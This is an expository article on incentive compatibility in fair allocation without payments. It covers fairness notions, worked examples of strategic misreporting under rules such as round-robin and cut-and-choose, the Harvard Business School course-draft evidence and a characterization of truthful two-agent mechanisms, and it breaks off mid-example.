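# Incentive compatibility in fair allocation when valuations are private

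## What does a fair allocation mechanism need to know, and what can it check?

Fair division is the study of how to share goods among people who all have a claim to them but value them differently. The mathematician Hugo Steinhaus began the modern field in the 1940s by studying how to divide a cake, and economists and computer scientists have since extended it to inheritances, divorce settlements, places on university courses and computing equipment. The Wharton School of the University of Pennsylvania uses a fair division method to allocate seats in its MBA courses. In *Leximin Allocations in the Real World*, Kurokawa, Procaccia and Shah (2018) reported that more than 100,000 people had used Spliddit, a non-profit website that divides goods, rent and credit.

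Most of these methods start from people's reports of what the goods are worth to them, so a person might get more by changing her report. A procedure is incentive compatible when each person does best by reporting honestly. Leonid Hurwicz introduced this notion in 1972, according to the Nobel Prize's *Popular information* on the 2007 economics award. It belongs to mechanism design, the part of economics that studies rules for people who hold private information and follow their own interests.

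### The model

A fair allocation mechanism distributes a set of goods among *n* agents. The goods may be indivisible, like a painting or a seat in a class, or divisible, like land or machine time. Researchers usually picture a divisible resource as a cake. Each agent has an entitlement and a valuation function. Her entitlement is the fraction of the goods she has a claim to. Entitlements add up to 1, so each is 1/*n* when the agents have equal claims. Her valuation function gives the value to her of every possible bundle of goods. The empty bundle is worth zero, and adding goods to a bundle never lowers its value.

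A full valuation function assigns a value to every bundle of goods, which means sixteen values for four goods and more than a trillion for forty. Most work therefore assumes additive valuations, in which a bundle is worth the sum of the values of its goods, so one number per good is enough. Bogomolnaia and Moulin (2016), in *Competitive Fair Division under linear preferences*, describe websites such as Spliddit, where siblings or former business partners each distribute 100 points over the goods and the site treats the points as an additive valuation. Asking participants to compare whole bundles becomes impractical beyond a couple of goods.

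An agent's report is the valuation she submits, which may differ from her true valuation. A mechanism is a function that takes all agents' reports and entitlements and returns an allocation, or a lottery over allocations if it is randomized. An ordinal mechanism uses only each agent's ranking of the goods.

None of these mechanisms uses payments. *Getting More by Knowing Less* (Gkatzelis, Psomas and colleagues, 2023) gives the usual reason, which is that payments in fair division are often infeasible or unwelcome, and counts their absence among the main causes of the field's many impossibility results. Fairness also matters more without payments, because agents have no other way to even out the gains from an efficient allocation, as *Fair and Truthful Mechanisms for Dichotomous Valuations* (Babaioff, Ezra and Feige, 2020) points out.

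### Why entitlements and valuations differ

An entitlement rests on something other people can inspect. *Dividing a cake for the irrationally entitled* (Brandl and Mackenzie, 2025) gives the examples of a will that divides a plot of land among heirs and a prenuptial agreement that divides a couple's assets. *Share-Based Fairness for Arbitrary Entitlements* (Babaioff and Feige, 2024) adds the seniority of students who want places on a course, the position of grandchildren in an inheritance that passes through several generations, and the size of the hospitals or states that compete for scarce medical equipment. The parties may still disagree about what a document means. For example, California's Proposition 39 requires school districts to share public school facilities "fairly" with charter schools and does not define the word, but both sides can read the same text and count the same pupils.

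Only the agent knows her own valuation. *Truthful-in-Expectation Mechanism with Constant Maximin-Share Guarantee* (Ma, Tao and Wang, 2026) describes a company that assigns scarce GPU servers to its teams. One team has a slower alternative that would do the job, but claims to have none in order to get ahead of a team that truly lacks one. The manager can check how many people work in each team, if a team bases its claim on that, but not how much each team would lose by going without a server.

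Much of the literature ignores this difference. For example, *Fair-Share Allocations for Agents with Arbitrary Entitlements* (2021) assumes a planner who knows both the entitlements and the valuations. The model in *Fair Division with Interdependent Values* (2023) is closer to the manager's situation, with public entitlements and values that depend on private signals.

How much a mechanism can check depends on the good. Bogomolnaia and Moulin note that an observer can inspect the productivity of land or machines once their new owner is using them, but cannot observe how much a family heirloom is worth to one sibling. Market prices can also be checked and used in place of private valuations, and *Fair Division with Market Values* (2024) reports that equal division by market value is still the dominant way to settle real disputes. But a market price is the same for every claimant, so it doesn't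 show that a piano may be worth more to the heir who grew up playing it.

Learning valuations can take a lot of work even when people are honest. Brandl and Mackenzie assume that everyone answers truthfully and count the questions a mediator must ask to divide a cake in line with the entitlements. If one entitlement is an irrational number, she can always finish, but she cannot guarantee a limit on the number of questions in advance. By contrast, the main mechanism in *Truthful-in-Expectation Mechanisms for MMS Approximation* (Babaioff, Feige and Manaker Morag, 2026) requires only a ranking of the goods from each agent.

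### What counts as fair

Suppose that Ana and Ben, with equal entitlements, inherit four indivisible goods. Their true additive valuations, in points out of 100, are these:

| | Piano | Painting | Clock | Rug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 60 | 20 | 12 | 8 |
| Ben | 30 | 30 | 30 | 10 |

An allocation is proportional if each agent gets at least her entitled fraction of the value she places on all the goods, which here is 50 points each. It is envy-free if no agent prefers another's bundle to her own. With additive valuations and equal entitlements, every envy-free allocation is proportional. If there are only two agents, the converse also holds, because an agent who has at least half the total value cannot prefer the other bundle. With three agents, a proportional allocation may not be envy-free. *Fair Division of Indivisible Goods* (Amanatidis, Aziz and colleagues, 2022) gives an example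 in which an agent who values four goods at 10, 6, 6 and 8 receives the first. She has exactly a third of the total value, but she envies the agent who holds the two goods she values at 6 each.

Neither condition can always be met. If there is one painting and both heirs want it, the heir who doesn't get it has nothing, which is less than half of her value for the painting, and she envies the other. No procedure can avoid this, because both possible allocations fail. A coin toss gives each heir half her value for the painting in expectation, so it is proportional and envy-free ex ante, before the toss. Ex post, after the toss, one heir still has nothing. Weaker fairness notions are meant to require only what is possible with indivisible goods.

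An allocation is envy-free up to one good (EF1) if any envy one agent feels toward another would disappear after removing a single good from the envied bundle. EF1 allocations always exist. Amanatidis and colleagues give a short proof in which agents take turns choosing their favourite remaining good. The agent who picks first in each round never envies those who pick after her. An agent who picks later may envy an earlier one, but this envy disappears if the earlier agent's first pick is removed, because the later agent makes each of her picks before the earlier agent's next one.

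The other approach fixes a minimum value. A share is a rule that uses only an agent's valuation and entitlement to compute the least she should receive, so it does not depend on how the remaining goods are split among the others. The maximin share (MMS), which applies to equal entitlements, is the most an agent can secure by dividing the goods into *n* bundles and receiving the one she values least. Ana's best division puts the piano in one bundle and everything else in the other, and the bundle she values less is worth 40 to her. Ben values three goods at 30 each. Two of them must share a bundle, so his best division puts the rug with the third, and his MMS is also 40.

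The truncated proportional share (TPS) is the proportional share after a cap on each good's value at the share itself. Formally, it is the largest number *t* for which

(1/*n*) · Σ min(*v*(*g*), *t*) = *t*,

where the sum runs over all goods *g*. For Ana only the piano reaches the cap, so the equation becomes (*t* + 40)/2 = *t*, and her TPS is 40. The cap removes the part of the piano's value that no division could have shared out. None of Ben's goods is worth more than 50, so the cap has no effect, and his TPS equals his proportional share of 50.

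As the two examples illustrate, the MMS never exceeds the TPS, and the TPS never exceeds the proportional share. Computing an MMS is NP-hard, meaning that no fast method for all cases is known, but a TPS is easy to compute, so an agent can check whether her bundle meets it.

Two criteria concern efficiency. An allocation is Pareto-optimal if no other is better for one agent and worse for none. The Nash welfare of an allocation is the product of the agents' values, and the maximum Nash welfare rule picks an allocation that makes this product as large as possible. For additive valuations, every allocation the rule picks is both EF1 and Pareto-optimal. Three of the sixteen ways to divide Ana and Ben's inheritance compare as follows:

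| | Allocation A | Allocation B | Allocation C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's bundle | piano | piano, painting | painting, clock |
| Ben's bundle | painting, clock, rug | clock, rug | piano, rug |
| Values (Ana, Ben) | 60, 70 | 80, 40 | 32, 40 |
| Proportional | yes | no | no |
| Envy-free | yes | no | no |
| EF1 | yes | yes | yes |
| MMS for both | yes | yes | no |
| TPS for both | yes | no | no |
| Pareto-optimal | yes | yes | no |
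| Nash welfare | 4,200 | 3,200 | 1,280 |

Allocation A has the highest Nash welfare of the sixteen allocations. Allocation C shows how weak EF1 can be. It satisfies EF1 because Ana would no longer envy Ben if the piano were removed from his bundle, and Ben would no longer envy Ana if the painting were removed from hers. Yet under C each heir prefers the other's bundle, Ana gets less than her MMS, and both heirs are worse off than under A.

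It is sometimes impossible to give every agent even her MMS or her TPS. If two agents each value three identical goods at 1 apiece, each has a TPS of 3/2, but one of them will get at most one good, which is worth two thirds of her TPS. An allocation that gives everyone her MMS always exists for two agents but can fail to exist for three or more, so researchers look for the largest fraction of the MMS that they can guarantee. Ma and colleagues put the best known fraction at 7/9, assuming the allocator already knows the valuations.

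### Fair on paper

All these definitions refer to valuations, but the allocator has only reports. Babaioff and Feige (2022), in *Fair Shares*, compare a share to a contract. The agent reports a valuation, and the allocator promises her a bundle worth at least her share according to that report, not according to her true valuation.

Suppose Ben wrongly guesses what Ana will claim and reports 20 points for the piano, 20 for the painting, 40 for the clock and 20 for the rug. Allocation B now looks proportional and envy-free, since the clock and the rug add up to 60 of his reported points. But they are actually worth 40 to him, and he would prefer Ana's share.

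Ben has himself to blame, and his misreport does not put Ana below any share she was promised. Babaioff, Feige and Manaker Morag note that a guarantee based on shares holds for every agent who reports truthfully, whatever the others do. Other people's misreports can still deprive an honest agent of everything above the guarantee, and if a rule offers no guarantee, they can leave her with nothing. Kurokawa and colleagues give an example from the allocation of spare classrooms. A public school has four free rooms. One charter school needs three and another needs two, and neither can use fewer rooms than it needs. A rule that fills as many rooms as possible gives three to the first school. If the second school claims to need four, the rule gives it all four, so two rooms stand empty and the first school gets none despite reporting truthfully.

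An allocator can remove the incentive to lie by ignoring the agents' reports. Kurokawa and colleagues consider a lottery that gives everything to a single agent, each with probability 1/*n*. Nobody can influence it, and it is proportional and envy-free ex ante because everyone faces the same odds. The lottery is worth 50 points in expectation to Ana and to Ben, but Allocation A gives them 60 and 70 for certain, so both do worse under the lottery. Cutting divisible goods into equal portions has the same defect. The extra 30 points come from a difference in taste, since the piano is most of the inheritance's value to Ana and less than a third of it to Ben. To achieve that gain, an allocator has to ask them what they value and give them a reason to answer honestly.

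### When honesty is optimal

A mechanism is truthful if reporting her true valuation is best for each agent whatever the others report. Economists also call such a mechanism strategyproof or dominant-strategy incentive compatible. Write *v*ᵢ for agent *i*'s true valuation, *b*ᵢ for any other report she might make, *b*₋ᵢ for the reports of everyone else, and *x*ᵢ for the bundle the mechanism assigns to her. The condition is

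*v*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ(*v*ᵢ, *b*₋ᵢ)) ≥ *v*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ(*b*ᵢ, *b*₋ᵢ))

for every *v*ᵢ, *b*ᵢ and *b*₋ᵢ. Her true valuation appears on the outside on both sides, since a misreport changes the bundle she gets and leaves her taste as it was. An agent in a truthful mechanism has no use for information about the others. She could read all their reports before writing her own and would still do best to tell the truth. Babaioff, Feige and Manaker Morag value this for the effort it saves as much as for the accuracy of the reports, because nobody has to work out a strategy.

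A randomized mechanism can satisfy a weaker condition, truthfulness in expectation, which means that no misreport raises an agent's expected value, whatever the others report. A lie may help under some draws of the lottery, but not on average. This condition suits agents who care only about their expected value, but a risk-averse agent might still prefer to lie. Universal truthfulness is stricter and requires honesty to be best even for an agent who knows the draw in advance. A universally truthful mechanism is a lottery over deterministic truthful mechanisms, so every draw has the limits of those mechanisms.

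Bayesian incentive compatibility assumes that each agent's valuation comes from a known probability distribution. It requires honesty to be best on average over the others' valuations, provided they too are honest, rather than best whatever they report. Ben might regret his honesty once he saw Ana's report, but he could not have expected to gain by lying beforehand. Gkatzelis and colleagues argue that the dominant-strategy condition is often needlessly strict, because people in real allocations seldom know each other's preferences in detail. However, the weaker condition depends on the distribution, and an agent who has inside knowledge or expects the others to lie may still gain by lying.

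All these incentive conditions concern direct mechanisms, in which agents only report their valuations, but real procedures may involve bids, vetoes or several rounds of choice. Allan Gibbard formulated the first version of the revelation principle in 1973, according to the Nobel Prize's account of the economics award (2007). The principle holds that if agents reach an outcome through dominant strategies in such a procedure, a direct mechanism can produce the same outcome from honest reports by applying each agent's strategy for her. Therefore, if no truthful direct mechanism can achieve some kind of fairness, no more elaborate procedure with dominant strategies can achieve it either. A parallel argument links Bayesian equilibria to Bayesian incentive compatible mechanisms.

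## How can an agent gain by misreporting her valuation?

Several of the best-known fair rules are not truthful, as examples with only two agents show. In each example below, one agent reports honestly, while the other uses some knowledge of the first agent's preferences to misreport her own to her advantage.

### Taking a contested good before a safe one

Round-robin is the turn-taking procedure behind the proof that EF1 allocations always exist: agents pick their favourite remaining good in a fixed, repeating order. Amanatidis, Birmpas and colleagues, in *Allocating Indivisible Goods to Strategic Agents*, treat it as a mechanism that collects the agents' valuations first and then makes the picks for them. Suppose that Carla and David divide four goods and Carla picks first:

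| | x | y | z | w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carla | 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| David | 0 | 5 | 3 | 2 |

With honest reports, Carla gets x, David y, Carla z and David w, so Carla's bundle is worth 6 to her and David's is worth 7 to him. But David doesn't want x, so Carla could have left it until the second round. If she misreports by ranking y above x, she gets y first, David gets z, and she gets x on her next turn. Her bundle is then worth 9 to her, and David's is worth 5 to him.

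Round-robin favours whoever picks first. The probabilistic serial rule avoids this by letting everyone pick at once. *Manipulating the Probabilistic Serial Rule* (2015) describes the agents as eating the goods, all at the same speed. Each agent eats her favourite remaining good and moves on to her next favourite when that good is gone. The fraction of a good she has eaten is her probability of receiving it in a lottery, or her share of it if the good is divisible.

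Suppose Carla and David use this rule for the same four goods, and each agent takes one hour to eat a whole good. If both are honest, Carla eats x and David eats y during the first hour. They then share z equally, followed by w, because both prefer z to w. Carla's expected value is 5 + 0.5 = 5.5, and David's is 5 + 1.5 + 1 = 7.5. If Carla falsely ranks y first, they both start on y and finish it in half an hour. She then eats all of x while David eats all of z, and they share w equally. Carla ends up with all of x, half of w, and half of y instead of half of z, which raises her expected value to 7 and lowers David's to 6.5.

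*Truthful and Almost Envy-Free Mechanism of Allocating Indivisible Goods* (Bu and Tao, 2024) describes the general pattern: if nobody else values an agent's favourite good, she gains by claiming to prefer a slightly less valuable good that others also want, because she then competes for that good earlier. The same lie works under both round-robin and probabilistic serial because the two rules are closely related. *Incentive Analysis of Collusion in Fair Division* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) proved that round-robin produces the probabilistic serial allocation when each good is split into a large enough number of identical copies.

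### Imitating the other agent's taste

For divisible goods, the maximum Nash welfare rule picks the fractions that maximize the product of the agents' reported values. The result is also called the proportionally fair allocation. Because the rule uses the size of the reported values as well as their order, an agent can gain by misreporting how much she values the goods, even without changing her ranking of them.

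Let Carla and David divide some land and a water supply, both divisible. Carla's values are 0.8 for all the land and 0.2 for all the water. David's are 0.6 and 0.4. Carla cares more about land relative to water than David does, so in any Pareto-optimal division she receives water only if she already has all the land. Suppose she gets a fraction *t* of the land and no water. Her value is 0.8*t*, David's is 0.6(1 − *t*) + 0.4 = 1 − 0.6*t*, and the product is

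0.8*t*(1 − 0.6*t*).

The product is largest at *t* = 5/6. It is smaller if Carla gets all the land and some of the water. Carla therefore gets five sixths of the land, worth 0.67 to her, and David gets the rest of the land and all the water, worth 0.50 to him.

If David reports *b* for the land and 1 − *b* for the water, with *b* between 0.5 and 0.8, the same calculation gives Carla a fraction *t* = 1/(2*b*) of the land, which shrinks as *b* grows. If David reports 0.79 and 0.21, Carla's fraction falls to 0.633. David's bundle is then worth 0.6 × 0.367 + 0.4 = 0.62 to him, and Carla's is worth 0.51 to her.

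The lie is easier to understand if we describe the rule in terms of prices. As Huang and colleagues explain, the allocations that maximize Nash welfare are those that arise in a market where every agent has the same budget and buys the best bundle she can afford. Suppose Carla and David have one token each. David buys some of both goods, which he would do only if their prices were proportional to his reported values. When he is honest, the land costs 1.20 tokens and the water 0.80. After the lie, the land costs 1.58 and the water 0.42. Carla still spends her whole token on land, so she gets less of it. David, the only buyer of water, now gets it for about half the price and has 0.58 tokens left for land.

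An agent can sometimes gain by misreporting her valuation under the proportionally fair allocation, whatever procedure is used to compute it. Cole, Gkatzelis and Goel (2012) note in *Mechanism Design for Fair Division* that no truthful mechanism without payments can always produce this allocation, even for two agents and two goods.

Indivisible goods create more opportunities for this kind of lie, because a small change in the reports can change who gets a whole good. In Ana and Ben's inheritance, the rule picks Allocation A when both report honestly, so Ana gets only the piano (60 points) and Ben gets the rest (70). Suppose Ana instead reports 50 points for the piano, 50 for the painting and nothing for the rest. Giving her only the piano then yields a product of 50 × 70 = 3,500, but adding the painting yields 100 × 40 = 4,000. The rule therefore gives her both, which are really worth 80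 to her, and leaves Ben with 40. She would have received the piano anyway, so she could move points from it to the painting without losing it.

### Cutting where the other agent is indifferent

Cut-and-choose divides one divisible resource between two agents. One cuts it into two pieces and the other takes the piece she prefers. If the cutter makes two pieces she values equally, she is sure to get half the resource's value to her, and the chooser gets at least half its value to her, so the division is envy-free. The cutter may have a reason to misreport her valuation, but the chooser does not, since taking the piece she prefers is best for her whatever the cut.

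Suppose Carla cuts a strip of land 100 metres long and David chooses a piece. Carla values every metre equally. David puts half his value on the first 80 metres and half on the last 20, which lie next to a road. Within each part, he values every metre equally. An honest Carla cuts at 50 metres. David takes the piece with the road, worth 69% of the total to him, and she keeps 50%. If she knows his taste, she cuts at 79 metres instead. David still takes the piece with the road, since it is worth slightly more than half, and Carla keeps 79% of the land.

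*Fair Cake-Cutting in Practice* (Kyropoulou, Ortega and Segal-Halevi, 2018) shows that the cutter only needs to know one point about the chooser, the one that splits the resource into two pieces he values equally. Her best cut is right next to that point, on whichever side leaves her the better piece.

### What a manipulator has to know

Some of these lies require much more knowledge than others. In round-robin, Carla needs to know only that David will not take x before her second turn. In cut-and-choose, she needs to know his halfway point. If she overestimates it and cuts at 81 metres, David takes the long piece and she is left with 19 metres.

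Under maximum Nash welfare, David needs a good estimate of Carla's values to profit most from lying, because exaggerating slightly too much would leave him worse off than honesty. If he reports 0.81 for the land instead of 0.79, he appears to value it more than Carla does. The rule then gives him 62.5% of the land and no water, which is worth 0.375 to him, compared with 0.50 if he reports honestly. A more cautious report of 0.70 would give him a value of 0.57, and it is safe as long as Carla's value for the land is above 0.70.

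Amanatidis, Birmpas and colleagues point out that finding an agent's best misreport in round-robin is NP-hard in general, although there is a fast algorithm for any fixed number of agents. This hardness offers limited protection, since an agent can still gain from a misreport that isn't the best one.

None of these lies is safe for an agent who knows nothing about the others. For example, if David's values in the round-robin example were the same as Carla's, he would take x as soon as she passed it over, and she would end up with 5 instead of 6. The simplest lie that requires no knowledge of the others is to exaggerate every value. This would work under a rule that maximized the sum of the reported values, because an agent who multiplied all her values by ten would count ten times as much. It doesn't work under Nash welfare, because it multiplies the product for every allocation by ten and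 so doesn't change how the allocations rank. Spliddit's fixed budget of 100 points also prevents it.

Some researchers conclude that manipulation is not a serious problem when people don't know each other's preferences, but Kyropoulou and colleagues answer that people who deal with each other repeatedly can learn them. In cut-and-choose, for example, if Carla cuts at 50 metres and David takes the right-hand piece, she learns that his halfway point is further to the right, and she can move the cut in that direction next time. After a few rounds she knows roughly where his halfway point is.

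### Who bears the loss

When one of two agents gains by misreporting, the honest agent loses value. The table shows the value each agent receives as a percentage of what all the goods are worth to her.

| Rule | Liar: honest → lying | Other agent: before → after the lie |
|---|---|---|
| Round-robin | 60 → 90 | 70 → 50 |
| Probabilistic serial | 55 → 70 | 75 → 65 |
| Maximum Nash welfare, divisible | 50 → 62 | 67 → 51 |
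| Maximum Nash welfare, indivisible | 60 → 80 | 70 → 40 |
| Cut-and-choose | 50 → 79 | 69 → 51 |

When another agent misreports, an honest agent still gets whatever the rule guarantees, which varies by rule. Probabilistic serial, cut-and-choose and maximum Nash welfare for divisible goods are all envy-free with respect to the reported valuations, so with two agents she gets at least half of her value for all the goods. For indivisible goods the guarantee is only EF1, and Ben drops to 40, below both his proportional share and his TPS of 50. David gets 50 in the round-robin example, but the rule doesn't ensure this, because round-robin also guarantees only EF1.

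According to Huang and colleagues, a single agent who misreports can at most double her value under round-robin, probabilistic serial or maximum Nash welfare for divisible goods.

When many agents lie at once, they can all end up worse off. Budish and Cantillon (2010), in *The Multi-unit Assignment Problem*, construct an example in which students take two courses each, through a version of round-robin. Course 1 has room for 60% of the students and course 2 for 80%, and all other courses have plenty of room. The students fall into three groups:

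- 30% like course 1 best and course 2 second.
- 40% like course 2 best and course 1 second.
- 30% like course 2 best and don't want course 1.

If everyone is honest, the first group always gets course 1 and has a one-in-three chance of also getting course 2. If these students instead ask for course 2 first, hoping to get course 1 in the next round, their chance of getting both doubles to about two in three, but they miss course 1 14% of the time. A student in this group might value the two courses together at 4, course 1 with some other course at 3.4, and course 2 with some other course at 0.8. Her expected value is 3.60 if everyone is honest and 3.43 if her group lies. If she alone went back to being honest, it would fall to 3.40, so she keeps lying. The other groups also lose, as the second group's chance of getting both courses falls from 75% to 66% and the third group's chance of getting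 course 2 falls from 100% to 80%.

### The course draft at Harvard Business School

Budish and Cantillon built this example to explain the draft that Harvard Business School had used since the mid-1990s to allocate elective courses. Each year the draft assigned about 9,000 places to about 900 second-year MBA students. Each student submitted a ranking of courses. A computer went through the students in random order and gave each one her highest-ranked course that still had room, reversing the order every round until everyone had ten courses.

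A student can gain by misreporting in the same way Carla did in round-robin. She takes her ten favourite courses and ranks those that will fill up ahead of those that won't, keeping her true order within each group. With hundreds of students, one person's ranking has practically no effect on when a course fills, and she loses nothing by waiting for a course that never fills. Budish and Cantillon proved that this reordering never leaves her worse off than honesty, whatever order the computer draws. She only needs to know which courses will fill, and the school largely told her by holding a trial run two months before the real one and publishing the results, with asterisks showing how many times over each popular course was oversubscribed.

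Lying is usually hard to measure outside a laboratory, because researchers see only the reports. Here the school had also asked students in May 2005 to name their five favourite courses in a poll that did not allocate any places. Budish and Cantillon compared the answers of 456 students with the rankings they submitted in July. Demand had changed significantly for 41 of 83 courses, and the direction of the change depended on popularity. Among the 12 courses that were at least twice oversubscribed in the trial run, demand rose for seven and fell for none. Among the 47 that had not filled, demand fell for 26 and rose for none.

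To test whether students had simply changed their minds after seeing what was popular, Budish and Cantillon ran another poll the following January, when students could no longer gain from a strategic answer. Demand differed from the May poll for only 16% of the courses, compared with 49% in July, so most of the July shift had been temporary. About 82% of the students submitted rankings consistent with a best response to what the others were doing.

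They then simulated the draft thousands of times, once with the rankings students submitted in July and once with honest rankings reconstructed from the May poll. The share of students who got their favourite course was 83% with the honest rankings and 60% with the submitted ones. The average rank of the courses in a student's timetable worsened from 7.76 to 8.35, compared with 5.5 for a student who gets all of her top ten. Under any reasonable way of valuing timetables, lying made 45% of students worse off and 5% better off. For almost all the others, whether they gained or lost depended on how much more they valued their top choices. The reconstruction probably understates the damage, because the May poll covered only five courses and Budish and Cantillon had to treat the July order of the rest as honest.

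Most of the harm came from congestion. The two most popular courses were the true first choice of 50% of the students, but 68% put one of them first in July. Both filled in the first round, and roughly a quarter of their places went to students who preferred another course. The students who lost most were those whose true favourites were popular, because they could not rank those courses any higher than they already did. Students with unusual tastes did best, because they could save their favourites for later and use the early rounds to compete for other students' favourites. The draft was also inefficient, since 84% of students could have taken part in swaps afterwards that benefited everyone involved.

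The school's draft does better, despite the lying, than the obvious truthful alternative, random serial dictatorship, in which students choose in random order and each takes all ten courses at once. Nobody gains by lying under random serial dictatorship, since each student gets the best of what is left. But only 47% of students would have received their favourite course, and the average rank would have been 8.94. A student near the front of the queue fills her ninth and tenth places with courses that someone further back wants most, because she has no reason to leave them. In the published version of the study, Budish and Cantillon (2012) kept the conclusion that the draft does better, and designed a new draft that reduces the harm from lying.

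### Laboratory tests

Kyropoulou and colleagues studied people with lower stakes, less information and less time to think than the MBA students. In 2018 they had 136 participants, mostly undergraduates at the University of Essex, divide eight computer-drawn "cakes". Participants divided each cake seven times, using a different procedure for each cake. The other agents were computer programs that always cut honestly, although the participants didn't know this. Participants saw only their own valuation in the first five rounds and everyone's in the last two. A whole cake was worth 120 points, which counted towards their pay.

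In cut-and-choose, an honest cutter gets exactly 60 points. The participants averaged 68 in the first round, 82 by the fifth and 89 in the seventh, so they had learned most of what they needed to manipulate the procedure before they saw the other agent's valuation. Once they could see the valuations, more than 55% also successfully manipulated Selfridge-Conway, a much more complicated procedure that produces envy-free divisions among three agents by having one cut, another trim and the third choose first.

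Many other lies backfired. In a symmetric version of cut-and-choose, both agents mark their halfway points and the cut falls midway between the marks. Participants would have earned 90 points in the first round by being honest, but they averaged 81. About 80% of them made at least one manipulation that was certain to hurt them. Some saw the other agent take the right-hand piece and then moved the next cut further left, which could only make their own piece smaller.

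The procedures that are envy-free under honest play still produced less envy. Participants preferred someone else's piece in 7% of cases under cut-and-choose, 18% under the symmetric version and 29% under Selfridge-Conway, compared with 49% to 93% under procedures that guarantee only proportionality. However, only the participants could lie, and the experiment measured their envy, not the envy of the honest agents they faced, which is the greater concern. A liar can also gain and still envy someone. Kyropoulou and colleagues give an example in which the first cutter in Selfridge-Conway raises her value from 1/3 to almost 4/9 by lying, but ends up envying an agent whose pieces are worth 5/9 to her. For the experiment, they also chose valuations that let participants gain a lot by manipulating, so lying may be less common where there is less to gain.

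Kyropoulou and colleagues survey earlier experiments with other procedures, in which people also tried to manipulate the outcome. In simple auctions, misreporting often prevented deals that would have benefited both sides. People lied under Adjusted Winner too, where two parties distribute points over the goods and the procedure then equalizes their totals, but the outcomes were much more efficient.

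People also misreport when they have nothing to gain. In *"Strategic" Behavior in a Strategy-proof Environment*, Hassidim, Romm and Shorrer studied highly educated applicants to degree programmes that used deferred acceptance, a matching procedure in which honesty is optimal for applicants. The organizers had told applicants this in several ways, but a large fraction still ranked an unfunded place above a funded one in the same programme. The funding had no conditions, and nobody would see the applicants' rankings. Weaker applicants were more likely to misreport in this way. Even when a mechanism is truthful, some people will need convincing that they can't gain by lying.

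## Can a mechanism without randomness be both truthful and fair?

Round-robin and maximum Nash welfare produce fair allocations but reward some lies. When goods are indivisible, deterministic mechanisms, which use no lottery, mostly cannot make honesty optimal and still be fair. With two agents and five or more goods, no deterministic truthful mechanism that hands out every good can guarantee EF1, and the fraction of the MMS it can guarantee shrinks towards zero as the number of goods grows.

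Researchers know these limits exactly because *Truthful Allocation Mechanisms Without Payments* (Amanatidis, Birmpas and colleagues, 2018) characterizes every truthful mechanism without randomness that allocates all the goods between two agents with additive valuations. The only earlier characterization without further assumptions covered two agents and two goods.

### Menus and trades

Amanatidis and colleagues proved that every truthful mechanism in this setting is a picking-exchange mechanism. Such a mechanism divides the goods into two sets before the agents report their valuations. The agents pick goods from menus in one set and may trade the goods in the other. Either set can be empty.

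In the picking part, each agent has her own group of goods and a menu of bundles drawn from that group. She receives the bundle on her menu that she values most, and the other agent receives the rest of the group. Each good in the group appears in at least one bundle on the menu, but not in all of them.

In the earlier inheritance example, Ana values the piano at 60, the painting at 20, the clock at 12 and the rug at 8, while Ben values them at 30, 30, 30 and 10. Suppose Ana may choose either the piano or the painting, and Ben may choose either the clock or the rug. Ana takes the piano and leaves Ben the painting, and Ben takes the clock and leaves Ana the rug. Ana's bundle is worth 68 to her and Ben's is worth 60 to him. Neither can gain by lying, because each person's report affects only their own choice, not what the other leaves them.

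In the exchange part, each agent starts with a fixed set of goods, and there is a fixed list of possible trades, each swapping some of one agent's goods for some of the other's. The mechanism carries out every trade that makes both agents better off according to their reports, and never one that makes either worse off. Suppose Ana starts with the painting and the clock, Ben starts with the piano and the rug, and the only trade on the list is the painting and the clock for the piano. Ana values the piano at 60 and her two goods at 32 together, while Ben values the piano at 30 and Ana's two goods at 60 together, so the trade goes ahead. Lying could only make Ana miss a trade she wants or end up with one she doesn't want.

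No good may appear in two trades on the list. Suppose Ana could swap her clock for either Ben's painting or his rug. Both might prefer either trade to none, but Ana would rather get the painting and Ben would rather give up the rug. Whichever trade the mechanism chose, the agent who preferred the other could block it by falsely claiming to lose from it, and would then get the preferred trade.

Ties between bundles also need care. Amanatidis (2017), in *Algorithmic and Mechanism Design Aspects of Problems with Limited—or no—Payments*, gives an example with eleven goods that combines picking and exchange. Agent 1's group contains four of them:

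| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Agent 2 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 1 |

Agent 1 may take a and b, or b and c, or d alone. She values b and c together at 10, the same as d. Agent 2 gets goods worth 3 to him if she takes b and c, and 11 if she takes d. The mechanism breaks ties by a fixed order that ignores the reports, so he can't influence the choice. If it instead chose whichever tied bundle left him with less according to his report, he could gain by pretending to value d most. Amanatidis and colleagues showed that every picking-exchange mechanism is truthful as long as it breaks ties sensibly, for example by a fixed order.

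The converse, that every truthful mechanism has this form, takes a long proof. It starts from a short argument about which goods an agent can insist on getting, and that argument alone rules out several kinds of fairness.

### The Control Lemma

An agent strongly desires a set of goods if each good in the set is worth more to her than all the goods outside it together. She controls a set if she receives all of it whenever she reports that she strongly desires it, whatever the other agent reports. The Control Lemma connects the two ideas:

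*Suppose that, for some pair of reports in which both agents strongly desire a set S, a truthful mechanism gives all of S to agent 1. Then agent 1 controls S and every subset of S.*

To prove it, let *v*₁ and *v*₂ be those two reports. Let *w*₁ be any other report in which agent 1 strongly desires S, and let *w*₂ be any report by agent 2. We change one report at a time to show that agent 1 still gets S when the reports are *w*₁ and *w*₂.

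1. Agent 2 switches from *v*₂ to *w*₂, while agent 1 still reports *v*₁. Before the switch, agent 2 had nothing from S. If the switch brought him even one good from S, he would gain by making it when his true valuation is *v*₂, because that good is worth more to him than everything outside S. This would contradict truthfulness, so agent 1 still gets all of S.
2. Agent 1 switches from *v*₁ to *w*₁. If this cost her a good from S, she would gain by reporting *v*₁ when her true valuation is *w*₁, since nothing outside S could make up for the missing good. This would also contradict truthfulness, so she gets all of S.

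Now let T be a subset of S, and suppose agent 1 strongly desires T but does not get all of it. She could do better by reporting that she strongly desires S, because she would then receive all of S, including T. A truthful mechanism must therefore give her all of T when she reports honestly, which completes the proof.

The lemma implies that every good has exactly one controller, whose identity does not depend on the reports. Suppose both agents report that the same good is worth more than everything else together. The mechanism allocates every good, so one of them must get it, and by the lemma that agent controls it. Whenever the controller reports that she values the good more than all the other goods combined, she gets it, even if it is worth a million times more to the other agent.

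### What control rules out

Proportional and envy-free allocations of indivisible goods do not always exist, so the most anyone can ask of a mechanism is to come close to the best allocation available. Amanatidis and colleagues used the Control Lemma to show that truthful mechanisms can't do even this. Number the *m* goods so that agent 1 controls the first, and suppose the agents value them as follows:

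- Agent 1: [*m*, 1, …, 1]
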